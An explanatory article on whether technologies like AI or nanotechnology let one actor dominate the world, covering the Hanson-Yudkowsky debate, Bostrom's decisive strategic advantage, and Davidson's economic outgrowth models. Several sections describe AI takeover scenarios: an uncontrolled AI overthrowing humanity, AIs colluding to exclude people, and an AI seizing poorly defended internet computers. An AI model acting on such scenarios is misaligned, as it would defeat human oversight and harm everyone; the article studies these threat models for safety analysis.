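# Winner-take-all technologies and total tech wars: does progress lead to a single dominant actor?

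## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory of artificial intelligence, calls a technology winner-take-all if it tends to give a single actor the option of becoming the world's top decision-maker. He argued in late 2008 that AI is such a technology. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed. He thought that leads in technology usually stay small, and that people who talk about a technology as a war for survival may cause one.

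### The exchange of November 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog about systematic mistakes in people's thinking. Hanson had written there since November 2006. According to the Alignment Forum's page *Overcoming Bias*, it was a group blog until the discussion site LessWrong was founded in 2009, and Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University in Virginia, after nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley then called the Singularity Institute. His main concern there was "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals would be good for people.

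*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the whole exchange, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. The exchange opened on November 12, 2008, with a thought experiment by Hanson. A company called UberTool plans to use its tools to improve its tools. It would keep the main improvements to itself and reveal itself only when its costs were so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

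Six days later Hanson summarized where he and Yudkowsky agreed and disagreed. They agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They differed most on the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this at less than 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it at more than 10%. Hanson relied on what economists have learned about growth and innovation, while Yudkowsky relied on a theory about what intelligence is and does, which he had largely worked out himself.

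The argument about winners began on November 27, when Yudkowsky asked whether advanced nanotechnology would spread across many countries, as computers had, or give one country a sudden military advantage, as the atomic bomb did in 1945. Hanson answered on November 29 with a post called "Total Tech Wars". Yudkowsky commented on the post that he called the scenario "winner take all" and had been planning a post with that title. He defined the phrase the next day.

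### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

Yudkowsky built that definition on a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who headed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can fend off any threat to its existence and supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

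The definition leaves open who or what the agency is and whether life under it is good. A democratic world republic would be a benign case. It could forbid an arms race and enforce the ban, while its citizens could still pursue conflicting aims, as they do in a liberal state today. A world dictatorship would be a bad case, and in one respect worse than any dictatorship so far, because no neighboring country would remain to overtake it, take in its refugees or serve as a model for reform.

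Bostrom's definition of a singleton also covers some arrangements that hardly look like government. A moral code that everyone came to follow would count if it were detailed enough to coordinate the whole world and enforced itself because people treated those who kept it better than those who did not. One reader of Yudkowsky's *Singletons Rule OK* (2008) objected that on so broad a definition we already live in a singleton. The objection has some force, but Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about narrower cases, in which a state, a company or an AI becomes dominant because of a technological lead.

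A lead large enough for this is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage". The term comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed human intelligence, and means a level of technological and other advantages high enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum's page *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the level needed depends on the circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. The page adds that domination may require that nobody can successfully attack the dominant party, now or later. By that standard, a country that could ruin its rivals but would be ruined by their retaliation does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

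A singleton is a state of the world, whereas a decisive strategic advantage is something an actor has, and neither guarantees the other. Nations could vote to form a world government even if none of them were strong enough to impose one, and an actor that was strong enough could choose not to. Bostrom therefore asks separately whether a project would gain a decisive strategic advantage and whether it would then suppress its competitors and form a singleton.

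### What "winner take all" can mean

The phrase covers at least four situations, which people easily run together.

In business, "winner-take-all" usually means that one seller ends up with nearly the whole market. The seller can hold that position for a very long time without gaining much power over anyone. According to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, China held a monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years and executed anyone who revealed how to make it. Romans paid high prices for the cloth and never learned to make it, but the monopoly did not give China control over Rome.

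Yudkowsky meant something much larger, the option of dominating the world. His definition covers only what a technology makes possible. It does not imply that an actor with that option will become a singleton, let alone that it will shoot or starve anybody.

An actor can therefore have the option to dominate without using it. The stock example is the United States, which was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. Readers of Bostrom's book disagreed about whether it really had the option, in an online reading group that Katja Grace (2014) led in *Superintelligence 7*. One argued that a ruthless early attack could have given the United States control of the world. Another doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled a country that had recovered from the German invasion. If the first was right, the United States had a decisive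 strategic advantage for a time and lost it without using it.

The last situation is a fight over the technology before anyone has it. One actor can come to dominate without such a fight, at least on the scale of a continent. The reading group discussed the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred Europeans prevailed with the help of local allies and diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity. The Aztecs had not been racing Spain to develop steel and gunpowder, because they did not know Spain existed. A fight can also occur over a technology that would not let the winner dominate. The United States and the Soviet Union competed hard to put a person into space. Both succeeded in 1961, about a month apart by Bostrom's reckoning, and neither dominated the other as a result.

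Hanson's phrase for the fight in advance, "total tech war", rests on two older ideas, zero-sum contests and total war. In a zero-sum contest, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Poker among friends is zero-sum because the money only changes hands. Ordinary trade is not, because buyer and seller can both end up better off, which gives them a reason to deal with each other again. In a total war, a society directs everything it has toward the struggle, including its factories, its workforce and public speech, as the great powers did in the Second World War.

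A total tech war is a contest, not necessarily involving armed combat, in which each side treats getting some technology first as a zero-sum fight for survival, and so refuses to share it, trade with the other sides or tolerate dissent at home. Yudkowsky disliked the term because he found it too combative. He complained that he had been talking about large, localized jumps in capability, and that it was Hanson who had inferred war from them.

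### Three technologies that serve as examples

Neither man was arguing mainly from technologies that existed. Three hypothetical ones recur in the posts.

Molecular nanotechnology would consist of machines that build products atom by atom, including copies of themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in the 1980s. It interested Yudkowsky because a factory that can make its own parts and solar cells needs very little from the rest of the economy. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination* (2008) objected that you can't simply bond any atom to any other and get something useful, so the chemistry may allow much less than the examples assume.

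A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to think and work as that person would. Hanson calls it an "em" and Yudkowsky an "upload". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggests that the first one might take hundreds of fast scanning machines and software to turn the images into a working model, but that its owners could then copy this worker, reset it and run it at different speeds. In 2008 Hanson expected emulation in about two to six decades, before hand-coded AI, while Yudkowsky expected hand-coded AI to come first.

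"Foom" is the debaters' word for a very fast, local rise in one AI system's ability through self-improvement. The system improves its own design, which makes it better at finding further improvements. In Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's view, an AI would probably go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week. Yudkowsky credited the mathematician I. J. Good with the notion of an "intelligence explosion". Locality matters as much as speed, because if all the world's AI systems improved quickly and together, the world would change beyond recognition but no one would have pulled ahead.

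### Four positions and three questions

Yudkowsky argued that some technologies contain cliffs, points where the next discovery gives whoever makes it the option of taking over the world, even if everyone has shared their results until then. He thought this was probably true of AI.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later reached a similar conclusion in a 2019 post, "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage". He argued that even if progress is gradual for everybody, a modest lead can grow until the others have no way of catching up.

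Hanson held two separate positions. The first is that technology leaders seldom get very far ahead, because ideas leak and firms need each other's products. The second is that the belief that a total tech war is under way can be enough to cause one. Someone could accept the warning about war but think Hanson too relaxed about leads, or agree that leads fade but expect rivals to behave sensibly whatever anyone writes about races.

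Evidence bears on several questions in this dispute. One is whether sole possession of a powerful technology lets its holder dominate everyone else, for which the American monopoly on the atomic bomb is the closest historical test. Another is whether leads in AI are growing or shrinking. A lead can be measured in time, as how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, or in capability, as how much more the leader can do today. If capability doubles every year, a one-month lead makes the leader only about 6% more capable, but if it doubles every week, the same lead makes the leader roughly twenty times as capable. If progress speeds up, a lead can therefore shrink in time while growing in capability.

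The remaining question is whether governments and companies that expect a race start one by preparing for it. This is the hardest to settle, because a race that people expected looks much the same whether they caused it or only predicted it.

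## The case that some technologies let one actor win everything

*Total Nano Domination* (by Yudkowsky, reprinted with its comments in Hanson and Yudkowsky) begins with the example of computers. People had used computers to make better computers for decades, yet no company or country had turned a lead in computing into control of the world.

### Why nobody won with computers

Yudkowsky's example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted tools that would make his team better at building tools, and Hanson had named him as the person who came closest to carrying out the UberTool plan. Yudkowsky thought that the team could not have pulled far ahead of the rest of the world even if it had kept all its work secret.

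One reason is that improvements tend to die out. Suppose engineers take a program that makes other programs run 50% faster and apply it to its own code. The program now runs 50% faster but is no better at speeding up programs, so the gain comes only once. A word processor is similarly limited because it saves only typing, and most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated typing's share of the work tenfold, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%.

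Yudkowsky described this with the letter k, which physicists use for the average number of further fissions that each fission in a lump of uranium sets off. In technology, k is how much further improvement each improvement brings. A first gain g then grows to a total of g + kg + k²g and so on. If k is below 1, the total is g/(1 − k), so with k at one half it is only twice the first gain. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky imagined a team whose 50% gain in productivity leads to another 10% and then another 1%, which makes it about 67% more productive overall. If the outside world has a thousand times as many people working on the problem, the team still produces only about one six-hundredth as much as the outside world does.

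The other reason is that every group depends on suppliers. A software team needs chips from a company like Intel and power from an electricity company, and it cannot improve the chips or make the power cheaper while other people produce them. It also gets most of its ideas from outside. If a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own researchers 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. The group can protect that small advantage by keeping its work secret, but secrecy does not make the advantage larger.

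### A technology that makes its own inputs

Molecular nanotechnology would remove much of this dependence, because the atoms around a factory would give it, in Yudkowsky's phrase, an "unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts". Its owner could then improve every stage of production and use each improvement to help make the next, without going through another firm.

Yudkowsky guessed that if someone sent a modern computer back to 1950, the recipient could not use it to take over the world, even if the recipient was the Soviet Union. The computer industry relies on chip factories, which nobody had then. A nanofactory with a library of designs for power generators and surveillance bacteria would be different, because it could make more nanofactories. Adding an uploaded mind would increase the advantage, because it would replace researchers as the nanofactory replaces suppliers. The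 owner would then need almost nothing from anyone else.

Hanson objected that futurists habitually expect more self-sufficiency than advanced technologies allow. Yudkowsky assumes that self-sufficiency and works out how much a short lead would then be worth.

### A week, a day and fifty minutes

Suppose a hundred groups are trying to build self-replicating machines, and one succeeds a week before the rest. Each machine copies itself, so their number keeps doubling. Yudkowsky cited a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that some such machines could spread through the Earth in two days. At that speed, the first group's machines would have covered the planet five days before the second group had any.

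The two-day figure needs some care. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) examines whether runaway machines could destroy the biosphere, and the figure probably comes from its scenario of airborne dust that lives on sunlight and carbon dioxide. Each speck would be about half a micrometer wide and copy itself in roughly 46 minutes. Starting from a single speck, the dust would become dense enough to blot out the sun in 2.0 days.

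But that calculation leaves out the time the dust needs to travel. Freitas estimated that, at typical wind speeds, machines released at one place would take about 30 days to spread around the world, and machines released at a hundred evenly spaced places would take 3 days. To finish within two days, a group would have to release them at about two hundred places at once. Machines that fed on plants and animals would also give off a lot of heat. If they worked slowly enough to add only about 4°C to global temperatures, they would need about 20 months to finish.

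Freitas concluded that in every scenario he examined, watchful authorities could detect the machines early and destroy them. But the defenders in his scenarios would use nanotechnology as advanced as the attackers'. In Yudkowsky's race, only one group has nanotechnology during the week that matters, so Freitas's conclusion applies better to a world where the technology has already spread.

Yudkowsky's second example assumes that many states have nanotechnology, trade designs, and are racing to produce uploads. One state is a day ahead. Its uploads still have some faults but are sane enough to do research, while everyone else's suffer seizures and memory lapses. Because very fast computers already exist, the leading state's uploads think 10,000 times faster than people.

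An hour gives the uploads 10,000 hours of working time, a little over a year. They use it to fix some of their own faults and reach 100,000 times human speed. The next hour gives them more than ten years, and by the end of it they may be running at a million times human speed. The other states are still 22 hours away from a working upload. Even at their original speed, the uploads would have about 27 years of working time in a day.

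A lead of less than an hour could matter too. If one state finds a way to make its uploads think 50% faster, it might have the improvement 50 minutes before anybody else. At 10,000 times human speed, 50 minutes comes to 347 days. If the uploads find two more improvements of the same size in that time, they will be thinking about 3.4 times as fast as they originally did when rivals get the first one. Today, a laboratory that improves a battery by 50% gets an article in the technology news, and often the battery is too expensive to manufacture. Yudkowsky feared that if states could rebuild all their equipment at once, news of such a battery could set off a military crisis.

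Hanson asked in the comments whether the leading state would have to create more uploads than all the other teams combined. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of material was not the point. He thought that about a cubic meter of advanced computers and a megawatt of electricity could run more uploads than a team had human researchers.

These results depend heavily on the order in which the technologies arrive. If people learn to make uploads while computers are still slow, the first uploads might think at a hundredth of human speed, and a day's lead would amount to 14 minutes of research at human speed. Yudkowsky himself said that such uploads would give no special advantage.

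The arithmetic also treats research as if it were all thinking. Suppose that a tenth of the work consists of physical experiments that nobody can speed up. Research can then go at most ten times faster, however fast the uploads think, and the 50-minute lead is worth about eight hours instead of a year. This is much less of a problem for uploads rewriting their own software, which they can test on a computer, than for uploads designing weapons.

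### Why nanotechnology might arrive smoothly

Yudkowsky had serious doubts about his first example. Machines that can only copy themselves do not let their owner govern anyone. The owner would also need weapons or surveillance, and would have to design them unless someone had already published working designs. A week might not be nearly enough time.

He expected design to be hard even after manufacturing became easy. He thought Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* was properly cautious about everything except debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken part would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. That assumption is optimistic, because even in computers, where people control every bit, it takes millions of programmers to make the bits do what people want.

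Self-replication also comes in degrees. A machine might make anywhere from 25% to 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from outside. Until it can make that chip, the number of machines cannot grow faster than the supply of chips. If twenty-five countries are racing and sharing some of their results, each may therefore reach self-replication gradually. By the time one country's machines can copy themselves from materials in the environment, many other countries will have machines that copy themselves from prepared materials. Those countries will also still have nuclear missiles, which would deter an attacker with crude nanotechnology.

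For these reasons Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive gradually and give no state a sudden advantage. He was less sure that people would stay calm while they waited. He asked what would happen to nuclear deterrence if American intelligence expected Russia to have self-replicating machines within a year and Russia expected the same of the United States, but he did not claim to know the answer.

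### The three landscapes

In the comments on Hanson's "Total Tech Wars", Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technological landscape, including smooth and steep ones. In a smooth landscape, nobody dominates even if everyone keeps their results secret. In a steep one, a participant can pull ahead through compound growth and dominate the rest if people don't share their results, but if they do share, even the leader controls only a small fraction of the total progress.

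In a cliff landscape, the next discovery can put one participant in a position to take over even if participants share their results. A participant may also stop sharing but keep reading what the others publish, and combine their results with its own secret ones.

Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably in the steep landscape and AI in the cliff landscape. This answers part of Hanson's warning about self-fulfilling prophecies. Expecting a fight can persuade people to stop sharing, but only in a steep landscape can that produce a winner who would not otherwise have existed. In a smooth landscape no one comes to dominate even if everyone is secretive, and in a cliff landscape sharing does not prevent one actor from dominating.

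Much therefore depends on whether he placed AI correctly. The exchange under *Total Nano Domination* contains only a brief preview of his reasons.

The most important is recursion. Engelbart's tools could not improve the parts of the brain that come up with ideas, but an AI that designs AI would improve the designer itself, so k could rise above 1.

He also expected what he called a hardware overhang. The world may already have far more computing power than a good AI program needs, but nobody yet knows how to write the program. Whoever works it out could immediately run it on a large scale, without waiting for new factories. One party can also deny computing power to others. Many people can use the same good design, but an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet could keep other AIs out of them.

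Yudkowsky also believed that AI depends more on insights than nanotechnology does, so the gaps between AI projects would be larger. If a program needs one key idea to work, competitors who lack that idea may get results years later, even if they have put in almost as much effort.

His remaining reason was that AI projects would find it hard to trade improvements because their systems' designs had so little in common. That was a fair description in 2008, but most developers of large language models have since built on one basic design, the transformer, and an improvement to one such model is often useful for another.

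Yudkowsky used the human brain as a precedent. He thought people came to dominate the other animals because improvements in thinking helped to produce further improvements, which Engelbart's tools had failed to do. This is a real case of one competitor leaving all the others behind. But a lagging laboratory can hire engineers from a leading one and read its papers, and chimpanzees could not learn from humans in these ways, so the precedent is weak evidence of how long a lead between laboratories would last.

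Yudkowsky's own account of computing raises a further difficulty. An AI runs on chips that other people make, just as Engelbart's software did. Spare hardware would let it grow for a while, but eventually it would need more. Yudkowsky expected it to find a way around this. In a definition of foom quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he said that within weeks or hours the system would be able to deliver advances that would take humans decades, probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology. His case for AI therefore relies partly on his case for nanotechnology. If such nanotechnology is impossible, or requires years of slow experiments, the AI will still need other people's chip factories.

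### Bostrom on the size of a lead

Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) with less emphasis on suppliers. He asked how far ahead the leading project would be when AI began its "takeoff", the rise from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. According to Katja Grace's summary, the leaders in his historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead. A project with that lead would probably complete a takeoff lasting days before the next project began its own, but if the takeoff lasted decades, the others would have time to catch up.

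The uncertain cases lie in between, where two projects are taking off at once. Bostrom thought that the one in front might still end up with a decisive strategic advantage, because progress could speed up along the way. As Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, explains, Bostrom treated the growth of intelligence as effort divided by difficulty:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

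Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Developers supply most of the effort at first, but after a "crossover point" the system supplies most of it, so each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next. Improvement then accelerates unless the difficulty rises just as quickly.

A hypothetical example shows how a constant 30-day lead can become a growing advantage in capability. Suppose a system's capability is proportional to 1 divided by the number of days left until its takeoff is complete, and a rival follows the same path 30 days later. When the leader has 300 days left, it is 10% more capable than the rival. It is twice as capable with 30 days left and 31 times as capable with one day left.

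The example assumes the acceleration, which several people doubted would happen. Grace pointed out that before the crossover most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Brundage reports that she also found surprisingly little evidence of a strong relationship between the money spent on a technology and how fast it progresses. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that intelligence may reach a limit as problems become exponentially more complex. Computers might then become as smart as people, with quicker access to knowledge, but not get much smarter.

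Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed to Grace's reading group, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. One reader replied that the team would not need to match the whole economy, since it could aim at a smaller target, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others produced. Christiano answered that a thousandfold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a rich company was more likely to have its own property seized than to rob everyone else successfully.

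Christiano did allow for one route that needs no such jump in productivity. People might suddenly discover that they had misjudged which resources matter. If the ability to do AI research turned out to be worth more than almost everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could find it held 90%. He also thought this unlikely, and that clearer communication could make it even less likely, because people who see such a change coming will bid for the resource in advance.

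Both men's arguments depend mainly on two premises. The first is that a group's improvements feed back into its own research strongly enough to outweigh everything the rest of the world is doing. The second is that its abilities multiply faster than rivals can copy them. If either premise fails, the leader gets rich and the others catch up. Yudkowsky's version also requires self-sufficiency, since a group that relies on others for chips or power can go no faster than they do and has to stay on reasonable terms with them. Both versions also require the leader to turn research into control over armed people who do not want to be controlled. The examples with uploads are the least informative about this last step, because they measure the lead in years of thinking.

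Even if all of this holds, it is unclear who would have the advantage. Bostrom thought that a small team could succeed first if most of the necessary ideas were already published. A government that saw this coming might monitor the team or take over its work, so the people who built the AI might not be the ones who controlled it. Grace added that AI systems could together be worth more than all human labor without giving anyone an advantage, if many parties controlled the copies.

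### When the AI is the winner

The single winner could also be an AI that nobody controls. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that a sufficiently smart AI would develop goals of its own that brought it into conflict with people, and that it would win easily. On their view, the company or country that built the AI would lose along with everyone else.

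Yudkowsky already leaned this way in 2008, when he interrupted his story about competing uploads to say that he did not believe it. In real life, he said, he would expect somebody to use the new computers to create an unfriendly AI, which would soon end the world. He added in the comments that it might not help if many AI projects advanced together and shared their results, because the AIs could reach a compromise among themselves that left humans out. A balance of power among AIs would therefore rule out a single winner, but it might not protect the people who made them.

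This is the main argument of the 2025 book, and it is far from settled. A December 2025 review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The last question returns to the dispute about landscapes. If progress is smooth, people may be able to learn from weaker systems and use them for defense before they face one that could defeat them.

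*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States should secure its AI research, warns that superintelligence could give an "unmatched strategic advantage to whoever builds and controls" it. A government that believes this will want to build it before its rivals do. But if the builder cannot control the AI, it gains nothing by finishing first and has reason to make sure that nobody finishes. Soares drew this conclusion in an interview (Bateman and Soares, 2025), where he urged the United States, China and other countries to join in stopping superintelligence. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) still expected catastrophe if anyone built such a system with present methods.

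A government that only half believes the warning may race anyway. Suppose it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50% no matter who builds the AI, and that its rival is certain to go ahead. Holding back would then not reduce the danger, and if the AI turned out to be controllable, the rival would have it. Such a government has a reason to stop only if it can get the rival to stop too.

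## The case that a small lead can grow into dominance without a sudden jump

Paul Christiano, who doubted that one team could outcompete the rest of the world, expected AI to change the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but ten to a hundred times faster. Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that picture in his 2019 post, but still saw a 30% or greater chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would get the option of taking over.

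### What a few months are worth

Kokotajlo thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about a decade. He also guessed that Germany in 1939 would have beaten all the armies of 1910 combined. Nobody conquered the world this way because no great power was ever thirty years ahead of all the others.

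Change that used to take thirty years would take three if progress became ten times faster, and less than four months if it became a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo thought leads of that length were fairly common in technology.

Like Yudkowsky, he pointed out that a leader can keep its own discoveries secret while using what others publish, so it doesn't have to invent more than everyone else combined. He expected the secrets to last, because spies and leakers would still work at human speed while research sped up. Christiano replied that a project also needs chips, energy and software from the rest of the economy, so projects that sold their technology to pay for them would soon grow much faster than one that kept everything to itself.

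Kokotajlo later found another mistake in his argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If each project finds 100 ideas a year, a leader who is 300 ideas ahead has a three-year lead. Once every project finds 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months, and the leader needs to be 3,000 ideas ahead to have a three-year lead.

If every project makes all its own discoveries, the leader's hoard of discoveries grows by itself and its lead in time stays the same. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from published work, its rivals read the same work and speed up almost as much, so the lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo withdrew his original argument, though he still believed that a lead of a few months to three years would be enough for dominance if a project managed to keep it.

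### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The same reasoning applies to whole economies. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone.

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. Davidson expects growth to accelerate after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any work people can, including physical work using robots. A country could then use its output to make more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output, so its growth rate would keep rising. Economists call this superexponential growth. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed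 up growth very much.

He illustrates the idea with a simple equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, and t is the number of years since then. The country's growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times its current output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, do not trade with or copy each other, and both have a k of 0.001 per year for each unit of output.

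| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 6% | 4% | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 15% | 7% | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 600% | 12% | 98% |

If both economies had grown exponentially at the same rate, the leader's share would have stayed at 60%.

The lag in time stays the same, as in the earlier example of the 30-day lead. The follower reaches an output of 60 after eight years and four months, and it stays that far behind for as long as the equation holds.

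Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to rich and poor countries. In its central scenario, poor countries automate their economies ten years later than rich ones, and growth under full automation rises to 18% a year. The delay leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been. Most of that gap arises because ten years of 18% growth multiplies output by 5.2.

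That model also explains why a lag can persist even when anyone can download the technology. An employer will replace a worker only if the machine is cheaper. If machines cost ten times as much relative to wages in a poor country as in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the poor country will automate the same job about ten years later. This explanation works less well for the United States and China, which both have plenty of factories, electricity and engineers.

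Davidson's equation cannot hold forever, because in the example it makes the leader's output infinite after 16 years and eight months. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that such a curve can still describe part of a real process well, but that something will probably stop the process before output becomes infinite. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Davidson's argument still holds, because the gap widens as long as the growth rate keeps rising and the time lag stays the same.

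But the leader's final share depends heavily on how high the growth rate gets. If growth in the example stopped accelerating at 15% a year, the leader's share would level off at about 78% once the follower reached the same rate. At 60% a year, it would level off above 99%. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything. At today's growth rate of about 3%, an economy 50% larger than its rival is 14 years ahead. If output doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would be seven doublings, and the leader would be 128 times larger.

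### Trade, suppliers and copying

Because countries trade, the leader may be a trading bloc rather than a single country. If the United States and Britain trade extensively, the relevant size is that of their combined economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow alone while all the other countries traded with each other, they would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

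He thinks the United States could get there if it led in AI. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 70%. Alternatively, the United States could act together with its allies, since their combined share is already slightly more than half.

Countries also depend on each other for particular goods. No country makes advanced chips alone, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson supposes that a complete break in trade cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of what remained. It could therefore use the threat of leaving to get a favorable trade deal, or cut its ties gradually. If output eventually doubles every few weeks, he argues, a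 short period of slower growth is worth accepting for economic dominance.

His own equation suggests that the harm from a break depends on when it happens. Because growth depends on output, cutting output to a third also cuts the growth rate to a third, and everything that follows takes three times as long. In the example, a break at the start would delay the leader's explosive growth from year 17 to year 50, while a break in year 16.5 would stretch the remaining two months to six. To stay ahead, the leader also can't lose a much larger share of its output than the other country does. If its output fell by more than a third at the start while the other country's held steady, it would become the smaller economy and the other country would outgrow it.

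Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. Countries behind the frontier can adopt technologies that others worked hard to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. AI has already spread this way. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, a graph in the announcement made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of any model they can buy access to, and they can buy a robot and take it apart.

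The most direct way to copy a leader's model is to steal it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A rival that stole the weights would have the leader's model at once, but would still need enough chips to run it and enough skill to improve it.

The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. Suppose that American AI can tell workers in a German factory how to build advanced robots. Most of the world's physical resources are outside the United States, so American companies would earn far more by selling their AI abroad than by keeping it at home. They would compete for the business, and many of the robots would be in Germany. The American government could prevent this only by forbidding sales that made the country richer.

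Kokotajlo thought that Davidson overestimated how easily other countries could copy the leader. If one country's research runs a hundred times faster than normal, human engineers elsewhere still need months or years to take a product apart and learn to make it, and by then it is obsolete. Once AI systems replace the researchers, fewer people could also leak secrets. Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying as well as invention, at least in countries with similarly good AI. He agreed that a country six months behind in AI might copy too slowly during a very rapid explosion in AI research. But the explosion would eventually end, and the followers could then get equally good AI while the slower work of building factories and robots continued.

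The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the leader can build most of the new physical economy before its rivals have comparable AI. If it can, their ability to copy the leader later no longer matters much. Davidson estimated that factories and robots would at first take about a year to double in number, which would give followers time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the research and the building to overlap, and thought three months might conceivably be enough for superintelligent AI to develop machines far better than today's.

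Another objection is that the winning group could itself split. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, any 51 could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first group. Davidson finds this objection interesting but thinks a shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could hold a group together. A single country also has a government that can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

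He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their restrictions on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power with the help of obedient AI could also make such an effort. If neither happens, he expects a lot of copying but is unsure whether it would keep the leader below 90% of world output.

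### Making a temporary lead permanent

Even a very large economic lead could disappear. If the acceleration ends and the leading country's growth slows again, a follower can keep growing quickly until it catches up. Coefficient Giving considers this one possible future for poor countries, along with another in which growth stays high everywhere and the gap remains.

Davidson describes a way for the leader to stay ahead even if its rivals later learn everything it knows. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected the rest could increase its output enormously. If a leader with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's resources, it would still own nine times as much as all its rivals together after they had caught up in knowledge.

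The leader would not increase its share by taking space resources in proportion to its economy, though. Its share would grow only if space itself were winner-take-all, so that a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the solar system. Davidson does not know whether this is the case. Other countries would have a strong reason to resist if they foresaw this, unless the leader could convince them that it would leave them alone.

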